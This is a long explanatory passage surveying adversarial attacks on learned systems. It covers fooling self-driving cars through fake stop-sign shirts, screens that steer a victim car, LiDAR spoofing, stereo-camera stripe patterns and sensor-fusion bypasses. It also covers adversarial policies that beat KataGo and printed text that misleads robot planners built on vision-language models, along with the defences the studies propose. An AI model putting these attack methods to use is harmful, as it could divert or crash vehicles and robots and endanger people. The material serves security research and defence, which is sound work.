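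Two other studies from 2026 ran closed-loop tests, mostly in simulation. Both attacked SimLingo, a vision-language-action model (a network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements). In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tried to make it stop for a stop sign that was not there. They altered a picture of a red camellia, which already resembles a stop sign in colour and rough shape, to make it look more like one to a detector. One pedestrian's shirt was too small for the picture to work, so they split it across two pedestrians' shirts, with the halves lined up from the car's viewpoint. In some runs, the pedestrians walked alongside the car to stay in view. The table shows how many times in ten runs the car made a full stop for the supposed sign.

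| Shirts | One pedestrian, standing or walking | Two standing | Two walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unaltered flower | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Altered flower | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The car stopped only when the pedestrians were moving. Walking kept the pattern in view, and the car slowed a little each time it detected a sign, until it stopped. The evidence that the altered pattern had an effect is weaker. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce so large a difference, gives a probability of about 3% for walking against standing, but 14% for the altered flower against plain shirts and 65% for the altered flower against the unaltered one. SimLingo reported slightly more stop signs, and fewer pedestrians, when the two walkers wore the unaltered flower. An ordinary picture of a red flower may be nearly as effective as one that researchers have optimised, and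 someone could wear it without intending to deceive a car.

Even the altered flower did not reliably stop the driving model SimLingo. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues chose SimLingo because it was the only one of the 27 available driving programs that stopped properly at real stop signs. The others would probably have ignored a false sign too, but without recognizing it as false.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, studied an attack that can steer a vehicle along a route chosen by the attacker without needing a crash, a sudden stop or any other obvious failure. A vehicle with a screen on its back drives about 12 metres in front of the victim. The screen shows one of five patterns, each optimised to make the victim steer by a certain angle. A rear-facing camera tracks the victim's response, and the attacker's software changes the pattern whenever the victim strays from the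 route. Sato and colleagues had to predict the car's movements, but this attacker can observe them and correct for errors.

The victim car reached the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 simulated routes with SimLingo, and on 34 of 39 with TCP, a driving model of a different design. Success across both models fell from 25 of 26 routes with one junction to 20 of 26 with three, because the car kept steering back toward its own route. Some of the failures occurred because the simulator software crashed. In tests on one route under 14 combinations of weather and light, the attack failed in heavy rain, which blurred the pattern, and when low sunlight reflected off the screen. A filter that smooths suspicious parts of the image reduced success from 13 of 14 routes to 9. In four of the five failures with the filter, the car had already completed 98 to 99% of the attacker's route.

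The diverted car ran no red lights and braked hard less often than it did in normal driving over the same routes, although it failed to make a required second stop at two of five stop signs. Tests that count collisions and traffic violations would thus miss most of what went wrong. The passenger arrives at the wrong place even though each movement looks ordinary, so in the ICRC's terms the failure concerns the broad question of where the car ends up more than the narrow question of how it drives.

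There is much less physical evidence. Sun and colleagues used a small indoor model car and displayed the patterns on a phone. The patterns steered the car left or right as intended, but it was instructed only to drive straight and had no destination. A real robotaxi also tracks its position and planned route, so it or its operator could raise an alarm when the two diverge. The researchers recommend checking the camera input against maps and satellite positions. That check would not prevent the steering errors, but it could reveal the diversion at the first wrong turn.

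### When stopping is not safe

A car designed to respond to these deceptions by stopping whenever something seems wrong would still be vulnerable to a false stop sign or a projected pedestrian, since these already work by making the car stop. Sato and colleagues point out that a car that makes an emergency stop can still be hit by vehicles behind it that fail to stop in time. On a fast road, a needless stop may be more dangerous than driving on.

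A stopped robotaxi poses a further problem because nobody on board can drive it away. In July 2023 a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel protested against robotaxis by placing traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise cars. The cars put on their hazard lights and stayed where they were until someone removed the cone. The city's fire department had already complained that stalled robotaxis were getting in its crews' way, so a stationary car that is safe for its passengers can still endanger people elsewhere.

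The cones were real objects on the bonnet, so they did not deceive the car in the way a phantom does. The protesters could exploit a cautious rule because the car's response was so predictable. The cars became unreliable in that they stopped providing transport, but anyone who had watched one of the protests knew what the next car would do. This is a counterexample to the ICRC's pairing of unreliability with unpredictability. Earlier research cited by Sun and colleagues found that harmless-looking objects or conditions can similarly cause planning software to keep a vehicle stationary indefinitely.

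Operators could program their cars to ignore objects on the bonnet, but a car might then drive off with a person leaning on it. A remote employee can look through the cameras, recognise a cone and send someone to remove it. This works because a stationary car can wait for help. At highway speed, a car must distinguish a projected pedestrian from a real one before a remote employee could look at the image.

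## False and hidden obstacles in depth sensors

Pictures on the road and painted walls can deceive a camera because a single image contains no direct measurement of distance. A common response is to add sensors that do measure it, such as the LiDAR on the Lexus that stopped in front of Mark Rober's painted wall. Researchers who defeat one sensor often recommend adding others. For example, *DepthVanish* (2025), which describes a pattern that hides objects from stereo cameras, suggests combining several ways of estimating depth, including LiDAR. But attackers can deceive depth sensors too, and the car's response then depends on how its software resolves disagreements between sensors.

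### Distance from an echo

The light in a LiDAR pulse travels to a surface and back, so an echo that arrives after time t comes from a distance of

d = ct/2

where c is the speed of light. Each nanosecond corresponds to 15 centimetres, and the echo from a car 30 metres ahead takes 200 nanoseconds. The sensor combines this distance with the direction of the pulse to place one point, then repeats the measurement in thousands of directions to build up the point cloud.

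A basic LiDAR cannot distinguish its own echo from another laser pulse of the same wavelength. The Velodyne VLP-16, the sensor used in most of the early research, waits about 667 nanoseconds for each echo, which gives it a range of 100 metres. If an attacker's pulse arrives 100 nanoseconds into that wait, the sensor records a surface 15 metres away. The attacker can only move a point nearer or farther along the line in which the LiDAR fired, so building a shape requires knowing when the sensor will fire in each direction. Older models fire in a fixed sequence, so an attacker who detects a few pulses can predict the rest.

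The same technique can hide an object by moving its points elsewhere. One version makes the points appear extremely close to the sensor, where most LiDARs discard them because measurements at that distance are inaccurate.

### A vehicle from sixty points

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, studied how false points affect the network that detects objects. They could reliably add 60 points to the point cloud of a VLP-16 lidar sensor, within an angle of about 8°, whereas a real vehicle can produce a thousand. When they gave Baidu's open-source driving system, Apollo, simple patterns such as a false wall, it detected no obstacle.

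They then used the network's internal values to search for a better arrangement of the false points. Apollo divided the road into a grid of cells and summarised the points in each cell with eight numbers, such as their maximum height. They calculated how rotating, shifting and stretching the group of false points would change these numbers, and looked for the changes that most raised the network's confidence in an obstacle. With 60 points, the attack created a false obstacle 2 to 8 metres ahead about 75% of the time, and Apollo labelled every one a vehicle.

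A small number of false points could create an obstacle because the software grouped them with real ones. In one case, it combined 20 false points with reflections from the road surface into an obstacle of 283 points. The software had already converted the point cloud into a grid, which discarded much of the height information that would have distinguished the road from an object on it.

In Apollo's simulator, a false vehicle made the car stop from 43 km/h within one second. The simulator moves the car exactly as the software plans, without modelling the physics. Stopping that fast means decelerating at about 1.2 times gravity, which is more than most road tyres can manage, so the result shows only that Apollo decided to brake hard. In another test, a car waiting at a red light stayed there after the light turned green. Apollo could drive around a stationary obstacle only if it was at least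 15 metres away. Cao and colleagues did not test the attack on the road, where an attacker would have to keep a laser aimed at a sensor on a moving car.

### Newer LiDARs

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested attacks on nine LiDARs released between 2016 and 2021. Better optics and electronics let them add more than 6,000 points to the VLP-16's point cloud, across more than 80°. Earlier work had estimated that imitating a nearby vehicle takes about 2,000 points across 15°. An attacker can therefore reproduce the whole shape of a car without finding a weakness in the network. This also undermines some of the countermeasures in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), because they relied on attackers being unable to inject a realistic vehicle.

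However, the VLP-16 was the only sensor on which the team could produce a chosen shape. Another older model, the VLP-32c, fires two pulses at once, so false points appear in pairs at the same distance. The newer sensors either vary the interval between pulses or give their pulses a recognisable pattern, called a fingerprint. Manufacturers added these features mainly to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other, but the features also disrupt attacks. On the Livox Horizon, for example, the interval varies by up to 0.3 microseconds, and an attacker who mistimes a pulse by that much misplaces the false point by 45 metres.

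To test whether such scattered points are still detected as a car, Sato and colleagues simulated the errors they had measured on five sensors. The table shows the results for PointPillars, a widely used LiDAR detector, trained on different driving datasets.

| Training data | Attack success, fixed timing | Attack success, random timing (average) |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
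| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| Apollo | 88% | 10% |

Random timing protected some versions of the detector well and others hardly at all. The versions trained on the Lyft and nuScenes data would report a vehicle from as few as ten of its points, so a badly scattered shape was enough to mislead them. This is a clear case of the ICRC's predictability problem, because someone who knew a car's LiDAR and detector design still could not predict how it would respond to this attack without knowing what data the manufacturer had trained the detector on.

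Random timing gives less protection against attacks that hide objects. Sato and colleagues sent pulses at the sensor more often than the sensor fired its own, so every measurement in the affected area picked up a false echo at an unpredictable distance. These echoes scatter an object's points, and the attacker does not need to know the sensor's timing. On the Horizon, the attack displaced about 80% of the points in the affected area. In a physical test, five real vehicles disappeared from the output of Apollo's detector for more than ten seconds.

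Pulse fingerprinting, by contrast, protects better against hiding attacks than against false vehicles. On the one sensor that had it, the Hesai XT32, the team could affect only about 100 points. In simulation, this reduced the success of hiding attacks by 63% compared with the VLP-16, but the success of false vehicles by only 3%. A real car still has plenty of points left after losing 100 at random, but 100 false points are enough for many detectors to report a car that is not there.

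### Hiding an obstacle from a moving car

Cao and colleagues had doubted whether anyone could aim the laser accurately enough on a real road. In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues removed much of that doubt in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. They built a system that automatically finds and tracks the LiDAR on an approaching vehicle and aims the laser at it. The system began attacking a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h from 110 metres away, and hid objects with a success rate of at least 96% until the vehicle was within its braking distance of 20 metres, about five seconds later.

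The team also adapted the hiding attack to LiDARs with pulse fingerprinting, the feature that had resisted it best in the earlier study. Like many image defences of the 2010s, fingerprinting proved weaker against an adapted attack. The attacker needs some knowledge of when the sensor scans each direction, and still needs specialised equipment and a clear line of sight to the car.

An object missing from the LiDAR's point cloud may still appear in the camera image. According to *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), hiding an object from LiDAR leads to a collision only under certain conditions, including that the attack continues with little interruption and that the car's software gives the LiDAR more weight than its other sensors.

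### Stripes and stereo depth

Stereo cameras are a cheaper way to measure distance. Two cameras sit side by side and photograph the same scene. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two images, and a distant one in almost the same position. If the cameras are a distance B apart, have a focal length of f pixels and show an object s pixels apart, its distance is

Z = fB/s

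Finding s is the difficult part. For each small patch of the left image, the software searches the same row of the right image for the most similar patch. A single poster on a wall matches well in only one place, but the stripes on a fence look alike, so the software may match a stripe to its neighbour.

Suppose the cameras are 12 centimetres apart and f is 700 pixels, so that Z = 84/s metres. An object 12 metres away has a shift of 7 pixels. If it carries stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, a match to the wrong stripe can give a shift of 11 or 3 pixels, and the software places the object 7.6 or 28 metres away. The same error in pixels produces a much larger error in distance when it makes the object seem farther away.

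Earlier attacks used light to create false matches. *DoubleStar* (2021) describes how two bright light sources can make stereo software mistake two separate spots for a single nearby obstacle. More recent work has used printed textures. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a computer-optimised texture that covers an object and makes its estimated depth blend into the background.

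*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) found that an attacker can control the estimated distance of a real obstacle with simple repeating patterns, without such optimisation. This is possible because small effects of image sampling and alignment influence which false match the software picks. On the ZED2, a popular commercial stereo camera, the patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. The researchers also tested a second commercial camera, two conventional matching algorithms, three neural networks and a model that combines stereo with LiDAR.

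University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) explains that researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of it appear closer than it was. In a driving test, half a second of this deception triggered emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving system. The team tested the attack at up to 40 km/h only in simulation. The braking result covers only an obstacle that seems too close. Making one seem farther away is potentially worse than causing a needless stop, since a car might then brake too late.

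Fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same mistake without an attacker, so Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, called it a safety problem as well as a security one. Operators could discover this natural version by running test drives past enough fences, but they would not learn from those drives how often the error occurs when someone chooses the pattern and places it on the back of a lorry.

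### Pulsed light and heat

High-dynamic-range cameras, which are designed for difficult lighting, have their own weaknesses. They take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them so that both bright and dark areas remain visible. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) aimed a pulsed light at such cameras. The pulses brightened some exposures much more than others, and the merged picture could come out too dark.

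In a test with a stationary car running OpenPilot and a light 3 metres from the camera, the area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames. In simulation, the effect fell sharply beyond about 10 metres and was weak by day. Some frames from a camera that took single exposures also darkened, so merging exposures cannot fully explain the effect.

Thermal cameras keep working in darkness, fog and glare, when ordinary cameras struggle, but heat can mislead them. The survey *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026) explains that the processing that makes thermal images usable can also make a small heat source look as large as an object. In one study it covers, this reduced a standard score for pedestrian detection by roughly 50%. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) reports that cold patches also work, with average success rates between 53% and 78% on five collections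 of thermal images, in tests that altered the image files directly.

The survey also reports that the score of a system combining thermal and ordinary cameras fell by about 45%, so the second camera gave very little protection. Driving software often gives thermal detections more weight when the ordinary camera's picture is poor. This is sensible on a normal night, but it lets someone who deceives the thermal camera control the combined result.

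### How fusion settles a disagreement

Early fusion merges the sensors' data before interpreting it, while late fusion detects objects separately for each sensor and then matches the detections. Late fusion makes conflicts between sensors easy to find because each sensor has its own list of objects. With early fusion, a network learns how to resolve these conflicts, and the rule it learns can be hard to inspect.

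Nassi and colleagues suspected that the Tesla in their phantom tests relied on its camera even when its other sensors detected nothing. A car that responds this way to any one of its sensors will still stop for a pedestrian hidden from its LiDAR, but it will also brake for a false vehicle made of laser points. If it responds only when its camera and LiDAR agree, it will ignore the false vehicle but may hit the hidden pedestrian.

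Adding a third sensor allows a majority vote, which can handle both cases. Cao and colleagues recommended fusion for this reason, but noted that it requires most of the sensors to be working correctly. All three sensors must also be able to detect the object. In fog at night, a camera may provide no useful data, leaving only two sensors to vote.

Fusion therefore helps most when an attack affects one sensor, the others have a clear view, and the software does not automatically favour the sensor under attack. Even then, a learned fusion network may not use the unaffected data well. Khan and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Cheng and others attacked detectors that combine camera and LiDAR data through the camera alone.

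### One object, several sensors

Sensors fail together if the attacker changes something they all measure. The shape of a solid object determines both where laser pulses reflect from it and how it looks in a photograph. In 2021 Cao and other researchers, who had full knowledge of the system they attacked, used this to design physical objects that both a camera-based and a LiDAR-based detector would miss. A 2024 study by Zhu, Miao and others extended the idea to radar, with objects that interfered with all three sensors and so got past the checks between them.

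Multiple sensors of the same type are even less independent. Many newer cars combine the pictures from several cameras into one overhead map of the surroundings. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, covered a full-size Audi in a printed pattern designed to disrupt that map. In physical tests on models whose internal values they had not used, the pattern hid 51% of the instances that the models detected when the car had normal paint. The pattern covers the whole car, so it appears in every camera that has the car in view. In their digital tests, an earlier design did little better than normal paint because its small patches were not visible from every angle.

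An attacker can also make one sensor's false data agree with another's true data. A camera gives a car's direction accurately but its distance only roughly. Every object inside a narrow pyramid of space extending from the camera falls within the same box in the image. In 2022 Hallyburton and others exploited this in what they called a frustum attack, a frustum being a pyramid with its tip cut off. They added false LiDAR points within the pyramid of a real car, nearer or farther than the car itself. The camera and the LiDAR then both detect a car in that direction, and a check that compares only the detections' positions in the image finds no conflict.

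Power Systems Design reported on this work at Duke University and described how a car could misjudge another vehicle's position until it was too late to avoid a drastic correction. The researchers suggested sharing data with nearby cars or adding optical 3D sensing to give the car a second measurement of distance. Stereo cameras can provide that second measurement, but *Illusion of Depth* has since shown that it is easy to falsify. An attacker would still have to make the stereo and LiDAR errors agree, which is harder than producing either one alone.

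Khan and colleagues simulated such a coordinated attack in software by inserting a picture of a pedestrian into a recorded camera image and a matching cluster of points into the LiDAR data. The detector detected a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave a real car in the same scene. This is weak evidence about systems that combine camera and LiDAR data, because the test used PointPillars, which the same paper elsewhere lists among detectors that process LiDAR point clouds. The false points may have been enough without the picture. The researchers also did not produce the signals physically, which would require aligning the two deceptions to within about 10 to 50 milliseconds.

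### How little has reached the road

Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies in this area, published between 2019 and 2025. Only 15 included any real-world testing, and fewer still covered a range of weather and lighting. Real-world testing can include photographing an object or attacking a sensor on a stand, so probably fewer than 15 studies used a moving car.

Only seven studies attacked systems that combine sensors, although most self-driving cars use such systems. Sixteen studies proposed defences that use several sensors, but the review found that they often gave no evidence that combining sensors in the recommended way would withstand the attack. Researchers have therefore done little to test whether more sensors solve the problem or whether coordinated attacks would defeat commercial cars. Few academic researchers have access to a manufacturer's fusion software, a closed track and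 equipment that can deceive two sensors at once. Common driving simulators are not an adequate substitute because they do not model laser timing or sensor saturation realistically enough.

### Consistency checks

Looking for readings that contradict each other is a more specific defence than fusion. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes attacks that use mirrors to create false objects in LiDAR data or hide real ones. The researchers put a thermal camera on their test vehicle to look for heat where the LiDAR reported an object. The false object was no warmer than the ground, which showed that it was not real. This check works well for a supposed pedestrian or running engine, but a real fallen crate or concrete block may also be no warmer than the ground.

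Checking LiDAR against an ordinary camera has a similar limit. If the LiDAR reports an object and the camera does not, the object may be false. But the camera also misses real obstacles in poor light, and *Seeing is Deceiving* warns that a simple check would then discard a correct LiDAR detection as an illusion. A check strict enough to reject false objects by day could therefore cause a collision at night, even without an attacker. Designers can relax the check in the dark, but an attacker can then wait until dark to introduce false objects.

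Other checks work within a single sensor, which avoids having to decide which of two instruments to trust. Domeke and colleagues compared the exposures in a high-dynamic-range image before merging them and rejected any that were inconsistent with the others. Their method identified the corrupted exposure in all 756 test cases and rejected no good ones. It reduced the typical error in the image's brightness from 60% to 13% but did not eliminate it. The tests used night scenes with three exposures each, processed in the researchers' own software. Manufacturers would have to build the check into the camera itself.

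Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that leading defences for stereo cameras did not work against repeating patterns. They proposed checking how similar the competing matches are. If several places in the right image fit almost equally well, the software can detect that the distance is ambiguous and discard the false value. This works for a striped fence as well as a deliberate pattern, because it addresses the cause of the false match. The car then has no reliable distance for that part of the scene, and must get one from another sensor or slow down until the view changes.

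## Go programs beaten by adversarial opponents

The deceptions described so far work through a sensor, but better sensors and more careful perception can't prevent every failure, because a learned system can also fail when it has perfect information. A program that plays the board game Go receives the exact position of every stone, and its opponent can only make legal moves. Researchers have trained opponents that beat one of the world's strongest Go programs almost every time, although these opponents lose to amateurs.

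### Winning by falling over

A policy is the rule a learned system uses to choose its next action, and an adversarial policy is one trained only to beat one fixed program. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) tested this idea on simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. Both had learned through self-play, playing against earlier versions of each other for at least 680 million time steps.

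The researchers froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it. Freezing made the runner's reactions a fixed part of the blocker's environment, so an ordinary trial-and-error procedure could find which movements led to wins. This black-box attack took less than 3% as many steps as training the runner.

The adversarial blocker never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. This blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal one. To find out why, the team replaced the runner's information about the blocker's position with fixed, typical values. The blinded runner lost 78% of games against the normal blocker but won 99% against the adversarial one. Seeing the blocker's posture had therefore disrupted the runner. Odd behaviour alone was not enough, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time.

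The method worked less well in a sumo game, where falling over means losing. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, which was very effective against one of three opponents but worse than normal play against the other two.

Retraining the runner against the contorted blocker cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. The team then trained another blocker against the retrained runner. The new blocker won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping the runner.

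### Measuring a superhuman player

These robots were clumsy by human standards, so their weakness might have been due to poor play, a possibility that can be tested in Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board wins. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying all the empty points next to it, called its liberties.

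KataGo was the strongest freely available Go program when researchers attacked it. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search, measured in visits per move, then explores how the game might continue. KataGo learned by self-play, and the version researchers first attacked had trained on about 57 million games.

Researchers can measure both the average and worst-case performance of a game-playing program, because the rules determine who wins and an identical copy of the program can play thousands of games. Average strength is usually expressed as an Elo rating, on which a lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) gives figures that put the 2022 version of KataGo at about 5,120 with 4,096 visits. The highest rating any person had reached was 3,877, and a player with that rating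 would win about one game in 1,300 against KataGo. The exact number is uncertain because the estimate depends on a chain of comparisons between programs, but KataGo was clearly far stronger than any person.

Worst-case performance is harder to measure, since nobody can try every possible opponent. If an adversary wins 90% of its games against a program, the program's worst-case loss rate is at least 90%.

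### Training an opponent for KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained their adversary much as KataGo's developers had trained KataGo, with two main changes. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This requires being able to run the network on chosen positions, but not knowing its weights.

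The adversary began training against early, weak versions of KataGo because it would have learned little from losing every game. Once it was winning more than half its games, the researchers moved it to a stronger version, and later they gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

The first successful adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo used no search. After the team added a rule that forbade early passing, this adversary lost every game. But passing is the best move in some positions, and another adversary learned to exploit the rule by setting up these positions.

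Training against the patched program eventually produced a much stronger attack. It won all 1,000 games against the original, unpatched KataGo without search and 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at 4,096 visits. The best human would expect to win about one game in 1,300 at that setting. In smaller tests of 50 games each, the attack won 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million. More search therefore helps KataGo, but at ten million visits a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits to find the right move in five positions from games it had lost, and it chose a losing move in all five.

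Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary improved little for a few hundred GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day), then abruptly found a strategy that worked. A tester with less computation available could have stopped before that point and concluded that KataGo had no such weakness.

The adversary was still bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Elo ratings are based on the assumption that a player who beats a champion will also beat a beginner. KataGo's rating was accurate for ordinary opponents but did not predict its losses to the adversary.

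### The ring that KataGo misjudges

The adversary wins with a pattern that people can follow. It first places a small group of stones that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds the group with a closed ring of its own stones. The adversary slowly encircles the ring from outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere instead of saving it. Once the ring has no way out, the adversary captures it and takes a decisive lead.

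In one game that an expert on the team analysed, KataGo had until move 189 to save its ring, with moves that someone who had played for a few months might find. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game and lowered the estimate only when it was too late, often one move before the capture. Like the high confidence of the image classifiers that gave wrong labels, this estimate gave no useful warning of failure.

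David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that information about liberties may travel through the network from stone to stone and, in a ring, return to where it started. If the network cannot detect that it has already counted those liberties, it will count them again and rate the ring as very safe. Wang and colleagues found some support for this explanation. When they moved or recoloured one or two stones to break a ring without changing who was winning, many versions of KataGo evaluated the position very differently. The ring shape clearly matters, but the test does not establish that double counting is the reason.

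### Other programs and human players

Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never win against such programs.

People transferred the attack much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was the strongest on a popular Go server. He won again after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a large enough advantage that a human professional would be practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the method against several leading programs.

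A match in July 2026 shows how hard it is to beat KataGo by playing well. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won two games to one, according to 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, but he had a two-stone handicap in his favor. A Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), valued the handicap at about 17 points, and he still lost the first game heavily.

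Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019 to practise and to analyse their games, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited this weakness before its discovery. Afterwards, anyone who had learned the pattern could predict KataGo's mistake well enough to win.

### Three defences

In December 2022, Wu began a mild form of adversarial training, starting a small share of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08%, from positions based on the attack. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games when KataGo used search. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved program, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing a ring.

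Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. In the second, they trained a new program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods and might therefore handle large rings of stones badly, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

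| Defence | Earlier attack's win rate | New attack's win rate | Computation for the new attack, relative to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | 0% | 47% at 4,096 visits | 13% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 0% | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Below 10% | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

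The last row needs some care because the transformer program had relatively little training and the 467% includes the compute used to train the original adversary, from which the new one started. Adapting that adversary took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the program. The result is still evidence against the idea that convolutional networks cause the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because a program that plays only opponents like itself may rarely encounter the positions it misjudges. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines convolutional and transformer networks, and Tseng and colleagues describe this hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable.

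Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. An amateur who knows how to stop one variation can stop them all, but the networks learned to handle the rings they had trained on without learning the general rule. One attack on the December 2023 version instead led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, far more than KataGo needs to play at a superhuman level, but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

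The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary beat the nine-round program in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Training against any single known attack also took little computation. In the nine rounds, the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defences, so a faster way of finding weaknesses would let developers train against many more of them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, MADRID, which searches for situations in which a learned player fails, without needing to train an adversary.

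The newest version of KataGo in these tests dates from May 2024, and the win rates may not hold for the current one. Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost all three games of a 2017 match against Google's AlphaGo, believes the weakness persists. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he said in an August 2026 livestream that people can beat the best programs by pretending to be hopeless players, even after giving the programs a nine-stone head start. He said the method came from people who had set very weak programs against strong ones, much as Wang and colleagues did. The report names AlphaGo as the program he has found a way to beat, and he said he would have won the 2017 match if he had known of the weakness then.

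### From the board to the road

Tseng and colleagues argue that a robust system should be easy to build for Go, because the program is far better than any person, its opponent has few legal moves, and it has trained against an opponent from the start. If defences fail in Go, the researchers expect more open-ended tasks to be even harder to make robust.

However, Go is unusually convenient for an attacker. The adversary controls half the moves in a long game, can practise in private against an exact copy of the program, and loses nothing when an attempt fails. Someone trying to make a robotaxi crash would have only seconds, would probably have no copy of its software, and might get hurt. A car can also have a separate emergency brake that does not depend on the learned driving policy, whereas nothing overrules KataGo's choice of move.

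Beating a car is also harder to define than beating a Go program. Gleave and colleagues chose games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, because driving is partly cooperative and even the best possible driver can be exploited. If a car always brakes for pedestrians, anyone can hold it up by stepping into the road, much as the San Francisco protesters immobilised robotaxis with traffic cones. Training the car to resist this could make it more dangerous.

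The results apply most directly to machines that learn how to act as well as how to see, especially if they learn in simulation against copies of themselves. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it, which lets an attacker practise against a model that does not change. Checks for false sensor data would not catch an attack carried out through another road user's behaviour, because that road user really is where the sensors report. Millions of uneventful miles among ordinary drivers would be weak evidence that a vehicle could withstand such an attack, just as KataGo's rating was weak evidence that it could withstand adversarial opponents.

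Researchers working on physical robots have begun to use trained attackers in a more limited way. *Keep on Going* (2025) describes an attacker that disturbs a humanoid robot's sensor readings and motor commands at the few moments when the robot is most likely to fall, so that the robot can learn to cope. The attacker acts only on the robot's own signals, within set limits, so it remains unclear how the robot would respond to a person who moved deliberately to unbalance it.

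## Robots misled by patches, printed text and falsified camera images

Many robots now run on general-purpose AI models instead of software written for one job. Some use a vision-language-action model, like the driving program SimLingo, which turns images directly into movements and leaves few intermediate steps to inspect. Others use a vision-language model as a planner, which processes the images and outputs a command such as "stop" or "pick up the cup" for conventional software to carry out. People can read these commands, but an attacker can also put text in front of the camera for the model to read.

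### How a small error grows

A robot arm run by a vision-language-action model completes a task in many short movements. Before each movement, the network uses a new camera image to calculate what to do next. An image classifier can mislabel one picture and still get the next one right, but a wrong movement by the arm changes the next image, which then shows a scene that the arm should never have reached.

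Suppose that an attack adds an error b to every movement, and that the network uses each new image to correct a fraction k of the error that has already built up. If eₜ is the arm's distance from its proper path after t movements, then

eₜ₊₁ = (1 − k)eₜ + b

If each movement adds 0.1 millimetres of error (b) and the network corrects 5% of the existing error each time (k), the error levels off at b/k, or 2 millimetres. After 100 movements, the error reaches 10 millimetres if the network corrects nothing, and 31 millimetres if the network makes the existing error 2% worse each time. Such worsening is plausible because developers often train these networks on recordings of successful demonstrations, in which the arm seldom strays far and so seldom has to recover. An attack that alters every image also interferes with the network's corrections.

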